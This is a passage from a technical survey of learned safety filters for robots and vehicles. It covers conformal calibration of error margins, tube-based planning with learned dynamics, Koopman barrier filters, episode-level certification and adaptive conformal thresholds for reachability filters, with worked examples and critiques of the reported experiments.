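With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 trajectories, $\bar\alpha$ is 6.1%. Strawn and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.01$, for which $\bar\alpha$ is positive only with at least 14,979 trajectories per round. Cherenson and Panagou instead choose the rank of the score from a binomial distribution, which permits a finite radius once the number of trajectories $n$ satisfies $(1-\alpha)^n\le 0.05$. For $\alpha=0.01$, this requires 299 trajectories. Both trajectory counts assume one score for each complete run.

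Cherenson and Panagou extend the approach to teams in which every robot uses a calibrated margin. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors are not independent, and each mission counts as one calibration example. If a mission succeeds when at least four of five robots stay within their error bounds, its score is the second-largest of the five robots' errors. The updated margin also includes a bound on how much changing the margins can increase that score. The robots compute the scores and margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer.

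### Predicting the reaction

A robot can also try to anticipate how people will respond to its plan. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) criticize calibration on simulations that contain only people, because people may react differently to a robot. Their controller first plans with all radii set to zero. It then simulates a crowd reacting to this plan, computes new radii from the forecast errors and plans again. It repeats these steps until the plan and the radii settle or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. A penalty on changes between successive plans keeps the radii from oscillating.

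The simulated people move according to ORCA, so the calibration is only as realistic as that model. Huang and colleagues also pool the errors of everyone in the crowd and assume that these errors are exchangeable. But the errors of two people who avoid each other in the same simulation are not independent, so the effective sample size may be smaller than the number of scores. The guarantee applies to each prediction step separately.

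Wang and colleagues train the predictor on the vehicle's planned inputs, so that a plan to brake and a plan to accelerate produce different pedestrian forecasts. They divide the possible situations into cells and calibrate a radius for each cell. If the error distributions within a cell can differ by up to $\delta_p$ in total variation and the permitted error rate is $\gamma$, they use the $(1-\gamma+\delta_p)$ quantile. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta_p=0.03$, this is the 93% quantile instead of the 90% quantile. The method has no valid radius if $\delta_p$ reaches $\gamma$. Smaller cells reduce $\delta_p$, but each contains fewer of the 200,000 calibration examples.

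In the simulations, pedestrians at a crosswalk reacted to an approaching car. With nine pedestrians and a simple linear vehicle model, the car succeeded in all 200 runs at an average speed of 7.4 m/s. A controller that recalibrated online succeeded in 93.5% of runs at 6.4 m/s. With a second vehicle model that included wind resistance, both methods always succeeded, and the car again drove faster with the new method. However, planning with the linear model and nine pedestrians took 117 ms on average, longer than the 100 ms between control updates.

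Some reactions do not need a larger margin. In *Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments*, Shin, Lee and Yang (2025) measure how much closer an obstacle comes to a possible robot position than predicted. Suppose a pedestrian is predicted to be 3 metres from that position but steps back and ends up 5 metres away. The usual score includes this as a forecast error of at least 2 metres, which enlarges the circle, but the new score does not penalise movement away from the robot position. Shin and colleagues developed the new score because even harmless errors can enlarge the usual circles until the robot has nowhere to go.

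How moving obstacles react to a robot also determines where it can safely stop. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) studies this for filters that, like a PSF, plan into a terminal set. A drone can hover anywhere clear of walls if moving obstacles avoid it when it is stationary; otherwise, the terminal set must lie outside the traffic. In one crowd simulation, a filter that assumed the worst possible obstacle movements prevented all 39 of a learned policy's collisions, but the share of completed runs fell from 95.5% to 83.1%.

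To recover some of that loss, Hu adjusts a bound $\bar a$ on the obstacles' acceleration during operation. The bound adds $\tfrac12\bar a t^2$ to the radius of an obstacle's predicted region and matters only until the drone reaches its terminal set. If the drone stops after 1.25 seconds, reducing $\bar a$ from 1 to 0.5 m/s² shrinks the radius by 39 centimetres. Obstacles that have stopped to let the drone pass can start moving again abruptly, which complicates the calibration. Hu therefore keeps separate bounds for slow and fast obstacles, so that the smooth movement of fast ones does not reduce the margin around those about to restart.

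## Calibrated error bounds for a learned dynamics model

The filters in the previous two sections used known dynamics for their own machine and calibrated only their forecasts of other agents. A filter that has learned its machine's dynamics from data can plan wrongly even with no other agents nearby. The model's error depends on the state and the input, which the planner chooses, so the planner can exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if the model overestimates braking force in a rarely visited state, the optimal plan may lead there.

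*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) calibrates a separate error bound for each step of a plan. It combines conformal prediction with system level synthesis, a method that optimizes a plan together with the feedback that corrects deviations from it. The paper's controller uses MPC to plan its own route to a goal, but a PSF could use the same constraints.

### An error bound for each planned state and input

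Let $\hat f$ be the learned model and $f$ the true dynamics. Each calibration example is a recorded transition from state $x_i$ under input $u_i$, and the model's error on it is $e_i=f(x_i,u_i)-\hat f(x_i,u_i)$. A second network predicts a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for every state and input, which describes the directions in which the model tends to err. For a planned state $z$ and input $v$, the score of example $i$ is

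$$
s_i=\sqrt{e_i^\top\,\Sigma(z,v)^{-1}\,e_i}.
$$

Examples closer to the planned point count more. An example $(x_i,u_i)$ at distance $d_i$ from the planned point $(z,v)$ has weight $\rho^{d_i}$, where $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The planned point has weight 1 and an infinite score, because its error is unknown. The controller normalizes the weights to sum to 1 and sets the radius $q$ to the smallest value for which the scores up to $q$ have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. The error bound is the ellipsoid of errors $e$ with $\sqrt{e^\top\Sigma(z,v)^{-1}e}\le q$. With $\rho=1$, all examples count equally, as in split conformal prediction.

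The covariance network affects only the shape of this ellipsoid. If it predicted twice the spread in every direction at $(z,v)$, all scores and $q$ would halve, and the ellipsoid would stay the same. For a given shape, only the weights change its size from place to place. In the car experiments, $\rho$ was 0.97, so an example at a distance of 10 still had 74% of the weight of one at the planned point. The bound therefore adapted only weakly to local errors. For the quadcopter, $\rho$ was 0.8, so an example at that distance had only 11%.

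The radius becomes infinite when too little calibration data lies nearby, which could warn the planner that it is leaving the region the data covers. With a permitted error rate of $0.1/15$ per step, the calibration weights must add up to less than 149 for this to happen. With 10,000 examples and $\rho=0.97$, the weights would fall that low only if the examples were about 138 units away, but the car's permitted area was 10 metres long.

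### What the coverage depends on

Weighted conformal prediction does not require exchangeability, but its guarantee weakens when errors near the planned point follow a different distribution from those in the calibration data. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between two score distributions is at most $\epsilon$ times the distance between the two points. The coverage is then at least

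$$
1-\alpha-2\epsilon\sum_i \tilde w_i d_i ,
$$

where $\tilde w_i$ are the normalized weights. The real state may also deviate from the plan, which costs up to another $2\epsilon$ times the longest axis of the region of possible deviations. If $\epsilon$ were 0.001 and the weighted average distance 10, each step would lose 2 percentage points of coverage. Over a plan of 15 steps, the union bound would allow a failure rate of 40% instead of the intended 10%, before counting deviations from the plan.

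Srinivasan and colleagues estimate $\epsilon$ only for a toy example, so the guaranteed coverage for their car and quadcopter is unknown. The assumption also fits noisy systems better than the noiseless ones they consider. Without noise, a trained model has one fixed error at each state and input. Two different fixed scores have a total variation distance of 1, however close the points are, so no finite $\epsilon$ works if the error varies smoothly. The toy example avoids this by drawing a random score at every location.

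### From single errors to a tube

An error in the first step of a plan affects all later steps, and new errors add to it. The set of states that the system could reach around the planned trajectory is called a tube. The planner linearizes the model around the plan, which gives matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ for the effect of the state and the input at step $k$. It writes the model error at step $j$ as $V_j\xi_j$, where $\xi_j$ is a vector of length at most 1 and $V_j$ turns the unit ball into the calibrated ellipsoid. The actual state and input are then

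$$
x_k=z_k+\sum_{j<k}\Phi^x_{k,j}\,\xi_j,\qquad
u_k=v_k+\sum_{j<k}\Phi^u_{k,j}\,\xi_j .
$$

The matrix $\Phi^x_{k,j}$ describes how an error at step $j$ still affects the state at step $k$, and $\Phi^u_{k,j}$ describes how the controller responds to it. They must satisfy

$$
\Phi^x_{j+1,j}=V_j,\qquad \Phi^x_{k+1,j}=A_k\Phi^x_{k,j}+B_k\Phi^u_{k,j}.
$$

A state limit $g(x)\le 0$ becomes $g(z_k)+\sum_{j<k}\lVert\nabla g(z_k)\,\Phi^x_{k,j}\rVert\le 0$, omitting a term for the linearization error. The optimization chooses the plan and the response matrices together. Didier and Zeilinger's robust PCBF fixes one feedback law and one error set in advance, so its margin cannot shrink where the model is accurate.

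Take the scalar system $x_{k+1}=1.5x_k+u_k$ with both state and input limited to ±1. Suppose the plan briefly leaves the region with training data, so that the error bounds for its first three steps are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.02. The table shows how the feedback changes the tube:

| Feedback on the deviation $e$ | Half-width after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Input held in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02, 0.13, 0.215 | 0 |
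| $-e$ | 0.02, 0.11, 0.075 | 0.11 |
| $-1.5e$ | 0.02, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.15 |

Without feedback, the planned state after three steps can be at most 0.785. With the strongest feedback, it can be 0.98, but the planned input must stay below 0.85 at the step where the correction may be largest. Strong feedback is better for a plan near the state limit, and weak feedback is better for a plan that needs nearly full input, so it helps to optimize the plan and the feedback together.

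The controller replans from the measured state at every step, so it never applies the planned feedback directly. The feedback only represents how the system could correct later errors.

### Feasibility and the length of a run

Large error ellipsoids can make the tube too wide to fit between the constraints, so the planning problem has no solution. The usual proof of recursive feasibility does not apply, because the controller only penalizes the distance to the terminal set instead of requiring every plan to end there. The controller also adds each new transition to the calibration data, and an unexpectedly large error can enlarge the tube and make the previous plan inadmissible.

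The guarantee for repeated planning is again a union bound over the first steps of all plans. Each new plan adds at least $0.1/15$ to the bound on the failure probability, so after 150 plans the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, even if distribution shift causes no loss of coverage. With the quadcopter's time steps of 0.05 seconds, 150 plans take 7.5 seconds.

### The car and quadcopter experiments

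Srinivasan and colleagues compared three controllers, all using the learned model. Plain MPC ignored model error, the second controller used a ball of the same shape everywhere, and the third used the ellipsoids described above. Each controller ran ten times in each test. The distances in the table appear to be measured from the obstacle's centre. The obstacle's radius was 1 metre for the car and 0.8 metres for the quadcopter.

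| Test | Controller | Successful runs | Mean closest distance | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, familiar region | Plain MPC | 10 | 1.152 m | 53 ms |
| | Ball | 10 | 1.202 m | 127 ms |
| | Ellipsoid | 10 | 1.207 m | 127 ms |
| Car, unfamiliar strip | Plain MPC | 8 | 1.315 m | 54 ms |
| | Ball | 9 | 1.376 m | 131 ms |
| | Ellipsoid | 10 | 1.464 m | 130 ms |
| Quadcopter | Plain MPC | 4 | 0.804 m | 63 ms |
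| | Ellipsoid | 8 | 0.809 m | 222 ms |

In the second test, the car had to cross a strip between two training regions. Inside the strip, the true dynamics steered it towards the obstacle and reduced its friction. The quadcopter has 12 state variables. Its model had no data from a shell 0.2 metres thick around the obstacle, where an extra force pulled the quadcopter down. One of the two failures with ellipsoids was a numerical breakdown without a collision.

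The ellipsoid controller did best in both unfamiliar settings, but ten runs is a small sample. If the runs were independent and the quadcopter controllers equally good, a difference as large as eight successes against four would occur about one time in six. The quadcopter controller also took more than four times as long to compute as its time step allowed. For the quadcopter test, Srinivasan and colleagues blended the covariance matrix with the identity matrix to make the controller less cautious. They omitted the linearization error in all tests, although the full theory includes it.

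In another car experiment, the car drove within 6 metres of the centre line, where the model initially had no data. At first, the actual errors fell outside the ellipsoids, and they moved inside only as the car collected new data. This happened faster with 2,250 initial calibration examples than with 4,250. A calculation with equal weights explains the difference. The radius is the 15th-largest score in the smaller set and the 28th-largest in the larger one, so it takes roughly that many large new errors to raise it, and until then the bound is too small.

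Avoiding unfamiliar regions may work better than quickly measuring the model's error in them. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a variant of the controller with an added penalty for distance from the calibration data. The car took a longer route around a circular region with no training data, and its mean prediction error fell from 0.0283 to 0.0034.

### How calibrated margins fail in closed loop

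Leaving the training region is not the only way to invalidate a calibrated bound. In Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, the bounds also fail because a new policy chooses different inputs in familiar states. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which adds nonlinear functions of the state to the state itself, so that a linear equation can approximate nonlinear dynamics. With $y_k$ for this longer vector, the model is $y_{k+1}=Ay_k+Bu_k$. If the barrier function has the form $b(y)=c^\top y+d$, the barrier condition is linear in the input:

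$$
b(Ay_k+Bu_k)\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,b(y_k)+m-\nu .
$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the barrier value may fall, and $\nu$ is a slack variable with a linear penalty. The margin $m$ is the 95th percentile of the model's errors on held-out data, counting only the part of each error that affects $b$. The condition protects a constraint only if the slack is zero and the actual error is at most $m$.

The policy that collects the data can hide a serious mistake in the model. Suppose a car's speed $v$ changes according to $v_{k+1}=v_k+0.1u_k$, and the policy always brakes gently, with $u=-0.2v$. In the data, the speed falls by exactly 2% per step. The wrong model $v_{k+1}=1.01v_k+0.15u_k$ makes the same prediction, because $1.01-0.15\times0.2=0.98$. It overestimates the effect of braking by 50%, but its error on held-out data from the same policy is zero, and so is the calibrated margin.

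At 10 m/s, the policy brakes at 2 m/s² and both equations give a next speed of 9.8 m/s. If a filter demands 5 m/s², the true next speed is 9.5 m/s, but the model predicts 9.35 m/s. With $B$ for the true effect of the input and $\hat B$ for the learned one, the error is

$$
(B-\hat B)\,\bigl(u-u_{\text{data}}(x)\bigr),
$$

where $u_{\text{data}}(x)$ is the input that the collecting policy would have chosen in state $x$. A safety filter is especially exposed to this error because its purpose is to choose different inputs from the policy. Calibration examples from the same states cannot reveal the mistake if they all contain the same inputs.

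Random variation in the inputs makes the mistake visible, provided that the variation is large enough. If the policy's braking varied by only 0.05 m/s², the wrong model would be off by 0.0025 m/s, which is easily lost among other errors. Kushwaha and Biron first collected data with little random variation, then trained new policies and measured how often the model errors stayed within the margin. They repeated this with stronger variation and some corrections to the data processing. The table shows median coverage across the trained policies, with a target of 95%:

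| Task | Weak variation | Strong variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, hovering | 72% | 96% |
| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 54% | 88% |
| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 80% | 96% |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 31% | 93% |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 23% | 64% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 18% | 53% |

Even with strong variation, coverage for the worst 2D hovering policy was only 18%. Enlarging the margin did not solve the problem, because the correction the actuators could provide fell to as little as 0.71 times the margin. When the available correction is smaller than the margin, the filter cannot meet its condition without slack. Fitting the model to data from the new policy restored coverage to 96%, but that requires running the policy before the model is valid for it.

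Srinivasan and colleagues largely avoided this failure with their car because they sampled states and inputs independently. Their quadcopter data came from optimized flights to a single goal, in which the inputs depend strongly on the state, so the same failure could occur there. Weighting nearby examples more heavily would help only if the calibration data contained inputs similar to the planned ones.

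The model also seems unable to represent ground contact well for the two running robots, whatever data it is trained on. Kushwaha and Biron therefore adjusted the margin during training with adaptive conformal inference, which raises it after a miss and lowers it slightly otherwise. Without this adjustment, the share of steps above the speed limit rose from 2.4% to 31.9% for Walker and from 0% to 72.3% for HalfCheetah. The method controls only the long-run miss rate, and the policy keeps changing while the margin adapts.

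In earlier versions of the same study, Kushwaha and Biron reported that the margin predicted how well a filter would work, and they derived safety theorems from conformal prediction. They withdrew both after repeating the experiments. The theorems assumed exchangeability, which training a new policy breaks, and the calibration sets were too small for the required quantile to exist.

### Certifying complete episodes

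Their replacement procedure tests the policy, filter and system together. The user defines an unsafe episode, for example one that violates any constraint the filter protects, and chooses an acceptable risk $\alpha$ and an error probability $\delta$. The margin is now only a setting to adjust. Before collecting any data, the user fixes the number of episodes $n$ and a list of margins, ordered from large to small.

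For each margin in turn, the procedure runs $n$ new episodes with the policy held fixed and counts the unsafe ones. If the count is $k$, the margin passes when

$$
P\bigl(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le k\bigr)\ \le\ \delta .
$$

The procedure stops at the first margin that fails and returns the last one that passed. With $\alpha=\delta=0.05$, a margin passes if at most 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe. If no episode is unsafe, 59 episodes are enough, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05.

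Testing several margins does not increase the error probability. The procedure can return a margin with excessive risk only if the first such margin in the order passes its test. That test uses new episodes, so the margin passes with probability at most $\delta$. The proof does not require an accurate model or a union bound over time steps. It assumes that episodes are independent and that the starting states and environment in later use match those in the test. Any later change to the policy invalidates the certificate.

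Kushwaha and Biron tested 80 policies trained with their filter, using 300 episodes per margin. They certified 68 and ran each of those for another 200 episodes, and the worst of these was unsafe in 4% of them. Of 120 comparison policies trained with other methods, 78 passed the test without a filter and 114 passed with the Koopman filter added after training.

The certified margins bore little relation to the calibrated ones. All 30 policies trained with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for the quadrotors and CartPole (a pole balanced on a cart) could be certified with no margin. The quadrotor policies rarely came close enough to a limit for the margin to matter. Walker came close in 69% of steps, and 80% of its episodes were still unsafe with the calibrated and adapted margin. Margins two to four times as large reduced this to 0.1%, but the average reward fell from 2,546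 to 318 because the robot mostly moved slowly.

Larger margins can also prevent certification. On CartPole, a margin eight times the calibrated one made the constraints incompatible, so the first test failed and the procedure stopped before testing the smaller margins. Kushwaha and Biron then ran a second sequence with new episodes and smaller margins, which raises the bound on the overall error probability to $2\delta$.

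In another task, a robot in a narrow corridor had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. The one-step filter could not plan this turn. It used slack in 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes were unsafe with SAC. None of the five SAC policies could be certified at any margin, because a larger margin only produced more slack. A planning filter could start the turn earlier, but it would need a model that stays accurate over several steps.

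Accurate predictions do not help if the actuators are too weak. A quadrotor that was 5% heavier than expected violated its altitude limit in every 3D episode. Replacing the Koopman model with a physical model whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller made no difference, since both models assumed the original weight. The motors could change thrust by only 10% of the force needed to hover, and the extra weight used up half of that.

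### Restricting plans to where the model is certain

A filter can also restrict its plans to regions where its model's predictions are certain enough. UPSi, a PSF from 2026, uses an ensemble of five neural networks that each predict a mean and a covariance for the next state. It uses these predictions to compute a certainty score for each pair of state and input. The whole tube must satisfy the usual PSF constraints, and every state in it, paired with its input, must also have a high enough certainty score.

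UPSi represents the tube as an ellipsoid at each step. Three errors contribute to the next ellipsoid: the current deviation after one step of the dynamics, the system's random noise and the error from linearizing the model. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shape matrices of two ellipsoids, a single ellipsoid that contains every sum of their points has the shape matrix

$$
\Bigl(1+\tfrac1\beta\Bigr)P+(1+\beta)Q,\qquad \beta=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}P}{\operatorname{tr}Q}} .
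$$

In one dimension, this simply adds the half-widths: errors of up to 0.3 and 0.1 give a total of up to 0.4.

The theorem guarantees that the tube contains every reachable state. It assumes that the noise is bounded, that the ensemble never underestimates the noise in regions where the ensemble counts as certain, and that the designer knows how quickly the dynamics and noise vary. The proof also treats the ensemble's average prediction as the true mean in those regions, so the tube includes no margin for error in that prediction. Conformal calibration would measure this error instead of assuming it is zero. In the example of the gently braking car, networks with different estimates of the brakes might disagree under full braking and trigger the certainty constraint, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

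In a test on CartPole with known constants and a well-trained model, the tube contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. Recursive feasibility requires the further assumptions that some terminal controller keeps the whole uncertainty ellipsoid inside the terminal set and that the shifted plan's tube is never larger than the old plan's.

The reinforcement learning experiments used a simpler filter that the theorem does not cover. It added variances, as one would for independent random errors, instead of half-widths. If each step contributes an equal error that neither grows nor shrinks, the tube after nine steps is a third as wide as it would be if half-widths were added. The filter used no feedback to keep the tube small and checked certainty only along the planned trajectory. For the drone, it scaled the ellipsoids to a probability level of 40%.

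It also made the constraints soft, with a high penalty on slack. When the solver found no solution, the filter continued its previous plan, and when that plan ran out, it passed on the policy's proposed input unchecked. The comparison was with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter, on three simulated tasks with eight training runs each:

| Task | UPSi: steps without a solution | XMPSC: steps without a solution |
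|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% |
| CartPole | 0.75% | 7.15% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% |

UPSi had fewer constraint violations than XMPSC during training, especially on CartPole and the drone, and achieved similar rewards. It intervened more often than XMPSC in these tests, but it also found feasible solutions more often. Computing time was the larger obstacle. Each optimization took at least 0.04 seconds for the pendulum and 10 to 26 seconds for the drone.

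## Learned reachability filters with calibrated switching thresholds

Planning a safe trajectory at every step can take seconds, as it did for UPSi's simulated drone. A faster filter uses a network trained in advance to estimate how safe each state is. During operation, the filter only compares this estimate with a threshold and hands control to a learned safe policy when the estimate falls below it. The threshold has to compensate for the network's errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proposes Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), which adjusts the threshold during operation.

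### The reachability value function

Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside the obstacle. If the machine follows a policy $\pi$ forever, the smallest $\ell$ along the way is its worst-case safety margin. The reachability value is the best such margin that any policy can achieve:

$$
V(x)=\sup_\pi\ \inf_{t\ge0}\ \ell(x_t^\pi).
$$

If $V(x)$ is negative, no policy can prevent a failure. For the braking car, $V(x)$ is the distance that would remain after full braking, which was also the car's barrier function. In general, $V$ satisfies the recursion that Tayal and colleagues used to learn their barrier function.

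Reinforcement learning can approximate this function for systems with too many state variables for a grid. A network $Q_\theta(x,u)$ estimates the value of taking action $u$ in state $x$. The largest $Q_\theta$ over all actions is the learned value $V_\theta(x)$, and the action that achieves it defines the learned safe policy. Training moves $Q_\theta(x_t,u_t)$ towards the target

$$
R_t=(1-\eta)\,\ell(x_t)+\eta\min\{\ell(x_t),\,V_\theta(x_{t+1})\},
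$$

where the discount factor $\eta$ is slightly below 1. In ACoFi, $x_t$ is the internal state that a world model computes from camera images.

The usual filter applies the nominal action if $Q_\theta(x,u_{\text{nom}})\ge\varepsilon$ for a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$, and the safe policy's action otherwise. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) points out that this switching can cause sudden interventions. A fixed threshold is also unreliable wherever $Q_\theta$ is wrong.

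### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction calibrates the threshold under the assumption that states are exchangeable, but successive states of a moving machine are not. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) replaces the fixed error rate with a working rate $\alpha_t$ that changes after every prediction. At time $t$, the radius $q_t$ is the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the past scores. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the new score exceeds $q_t$ (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit).

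The working rate should fall after a miss, so that the next region is wider, and rise after a hit. It should also stay level over time exactly when the share of misses equals the target $\alpha$. Moving it in proportion to $\alpha-\text{err}_t$ does both:

$$
\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).
$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

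The long-run guarantee follows in two steps. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the radius becomes infinite. An infinite region cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. In the same way, a rate above 1 produces an empty region, which always misses. The rate therefore never leaves the interval from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. With $m_T$ for the share of misses in the first $T$ steps, adding up the updates gives $\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma T(\alpha-m_T)$. Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ lies in that interval, Gibbs and Candès obtain

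$$
\lvert m_T-\alpha\rvert\ \le\ \frac1T\left(1+\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).
$$

The proof makes no assumptions about how the data arise. For $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the bound is $19/T$, so the miss rate is at most 29% after 100 steps and 11.9% after 1,000. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the regions steadier but loosens the bound. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma=0.005$ in their experiments, which gives a bound of $181/T$.

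The guarantee is also weak because correct long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time, as Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) stress in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. For example, a predictor that outputs an infinite region nine times and an empty one the tenth time has a miss rate of exactly 10% without using any data.

### ACoFi's score and threshold

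ACoFi applies this update to errors in the learned value. Only overestimates of safety are dangerous, so the score is

$$
S_t=\max\{Q_\theta(x_t,u_t)-R_t,\ 0\}.
$$

The filter can compute it one step later, when it knows $x_{t+1}$ and hence $R_t$. The conformal region for $R_t$ is the interval from $Q_\theta(x_t,u_t)-q_t$ upwards. By its definition, $R_t$ is at most $(1-\eta)\ell(x_t)+\eta V_\theta(x_{t+1})$. If the interval contains $R_t$, the next state's value is therefore at least

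$$
B_t=\frac{Q_\theta(x_t,u_t)-q_t-(1-\eta)\,\ell(x_t)}{\eta}.
$$

The nominal action passes only if this lower bound exceeds $\varepsilon$, so $Q_\theta(x_t,u_{\text{nom}})$ must exceed $q_t+\eta\varepsilon+(1-\eta)\ell(x_t)$. With $\eta=0.98$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an obstacle 3 units away, the threshold is $q_t+0.158$. A nominal action with an estimated value of 1 passes if $q_t$ is 0.5, but the filter switches to the safe policy if $q_t$ is 0.9.

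With $n$ recorded scores, the quantile is infinite when $\alpha_t<1/(n+1)$. No nominal action can then pass, so the safe policy takes over regardless of the network's estimate. In the experiments, the target miss rate was 0.2 and the step size was 0.05, so five misses in a row from $\alpha_t=0.2$ are enough to force a switch. The safe policy also takes over for a few steps near the start of a run, when there are too few scores for a finite quantile.

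When $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, ACoFi sets the quantile to zero and uses the network's estimate without a correction. Gibbs and Candès instead use an empty region, which forces a miss. With a quantile of zero, a score of zero still counts as a hit, so $\alpha_t$ can keep rising as long as the network does not overestimate safety. If $\alpha_t$ has reached 2, the threshold starts to respond only after about 25 misses in a row. The upper bound on the miss rate still holds, because it only requires that $\alpha_t$ cannot fall far below zero.

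### What the theorem bounds

By the theorem, $V_\theta(x_{t+1})\ge B_t$ holds in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of steps in the long run. This limits how often the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty is wrong. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee.

The coverage guarantee does not give the probability of a collision in a single run, because all the permitted misses could occur in the few seconds when the machine is close to an obstacle. It also does not ensure that the safe policy succeeds. When the quantile is infinite, $B_t$ is minus infinity and the inequality holds automatically, so a step counts as covered even if the safe policy drives into an obstacle. The inequality also concerns the learned value $V_\theta$, which may be positive in a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

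A corollary sets $\alpha$ as the limit on the share of steps in which a nominal action leads to a value below $\varepsilon$. This share is calculated over all steps, including those under the safe policy. Huriot and colleagues also apply the limit to the nominal policy's steps alone, which does not follow. If the nominal policy acts in only half of the steps and $\alpha$ is 0.2, up to 40% of its actions could lead to a value below $\varepsilon$.

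### Results with the Dubins car and Safety Gymnasium

The first test used a Dubins car, a vehicle model that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its nominal controller drove towards a goal and ignored two obstacles on the way. In three of the four conditions, random disturbances changed the speed, the steering or both, although the networks had learned from undisturbed driving. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value is at most $\varepsilon=0.1$.

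| Condition | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Safe-policy steps, fixed threshold | Safe-policy steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Every car reached its goal five times in every run, so the extra caution did little to hinder them. The theorem does not account for this improvement, because with $\alpha=0.2$ it allows about 120 bad steps per run, and even the car without a filter had at most 20.

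Part of the gain may simply come from a higher threshold. When the nearest obstacle is 10 units away, even a quantile of zero gives ACoFi a threshold of 0.298, three times the fixed threshold $\varepsilon$. Huriot and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ because it gave the fixed filter the best balance between safety and reaching the goal, but they report no results for a stricter fixed filter.

The second test, from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, is better evidence for adaptation. A car with two independently driven wheels had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only camera images. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. In this test, a step counts as unsafe if the learned value is negative.

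| Filter | Unsafe steps | Safe-policy steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With $\alpha=0.2$, ACoFi used the safe policy slightly less often than the fixed filter but had only a quarter as many unsafe steps, so it must have intervened at better moments. However, both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached by about 80% or more. In both tests, the network that the filter relies on also determines which steps count as unsafe, so the number of unsafe steps does not show how many collisions occurred.

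### When the score misses the error

ACoFi's score compares the network's estimate with a target that comes from the same network one step later. If the network is wrong in the same way at both steps, the score is zero.

Suppose the braking car has learned its value function on dry roads and now drives on the wet road, where it needs 12.5 metres to stop instead of 10. As long as it keeps its speed, the learned value falls as predicted, and every score is zero. With 11 metres left, the filter brakes, because another step at constant speed would leave a learned value of zero. The first error appears only after the car starts braking, when it is too late to stop in time. That error is only 0.2 metres, the drop in the learned value during the first braking step, whereas the full error of 2.5 metres builds up over the 25 steps of a complete stop. Adding 0.2 metres to the threshold would not make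 the car brake any earlier on its next approach.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a similar failure in simulation. A Dubins car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, the threshold did not change, and the car hit an obstacle. The paper's own filter measures prediction error as the distance between the internal state the world model predicted and the one it infers from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest value $V_\theta$ within that radius of the predicted state. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

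They also tested both filters on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi prevented few of the failures, while the new filter prevented most of them. The new filter took 40 ms per step and ACoFi took 17 ms. Cao and Bansal say their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. It would also react too late on the wet road, because the world model's predictions are correct until the car brakes.

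### Calibrating before deployment

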